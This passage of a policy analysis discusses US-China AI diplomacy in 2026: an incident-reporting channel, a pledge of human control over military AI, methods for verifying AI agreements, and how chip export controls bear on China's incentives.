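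China accepted within a week, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announce a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The American statement refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would count or what each side would have to report. In mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

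An incident channel lets each government control what the other learns. If an American laboratory lost control of a model, China would hear about it only if the American government knew and chose to disclose it. The channel resembles the notices that nuclear-weapon states send when they withdraw material from safeguards, but at a selected plant the IAEA has at least measured the material beforehand.

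Trump has also resisted going further. At the start of October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Bessent was more positive on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to share methods for testing models. But at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November.

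The talks have treated military AI as a matter of how commanders should behave. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "major" military operations, which is a much narrower promise. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control and does not mention a military agreement. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

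The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep a human involved when AI is used in the command and control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this agreement with official talks about military uses of AI. A promise to keep a human involved is easy to make because an outsider can hardly check it. An inspector would have to be in the command post, or read its records, to know who had made a decision.

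In September the US and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, which ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) describes separately from the AI channel. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, would link the two subjects more closely through subgroups for military and non-military incidents and a role for existing defence hotlines. Neither government has said whether it would use the AI channel to discuss an accident with a military model.

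Experts from the two countries have gone further than their governments. The paper by Shih and colleagues, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, has twelve Chinese and Western authors. It discusses how to turn a general aim into a checkable claim, and groups the methods for checking as oversight-based, proof-based or infrastructure-based. The zero-knowledge proofs described above would be proof-based, and a count of chips would probably be infrastructure-based. Shih and colleagues offer the paper as preparation for more capable systems and do not present any of the methods as ready for a treaty. The abstract does not mention military systems.

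Agreement among experts has some value, but even the Trilateral Initiative, which ministers had launched, lapsed when new governments lost interest. Shih and colleagues have less official backing than the initiative had.

The American government has meanwhile withheld the benefit most likely to win a firmer commitment from China. India accepted lasting safeguards because it needed uranium, and the nearest equivalent for China would be advanced chips. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that export controls on chips were not part of the talks. In mid-November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls and extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Sheehan supports keeping export controls separate from AI safety because he thinks a country that improves safety only as a concession will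 do it badly. That worry is sensible for testing models, which depends on effort and good faith, but it applies less to inspection. India accepted inspectors mainly to get fuel, and it has still had to let them in.

Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy, as it tries to build its own supply. If China succeeds, American chips will lose their value as an inducement, and a register of exports will cover a shrinking share of China's compute. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
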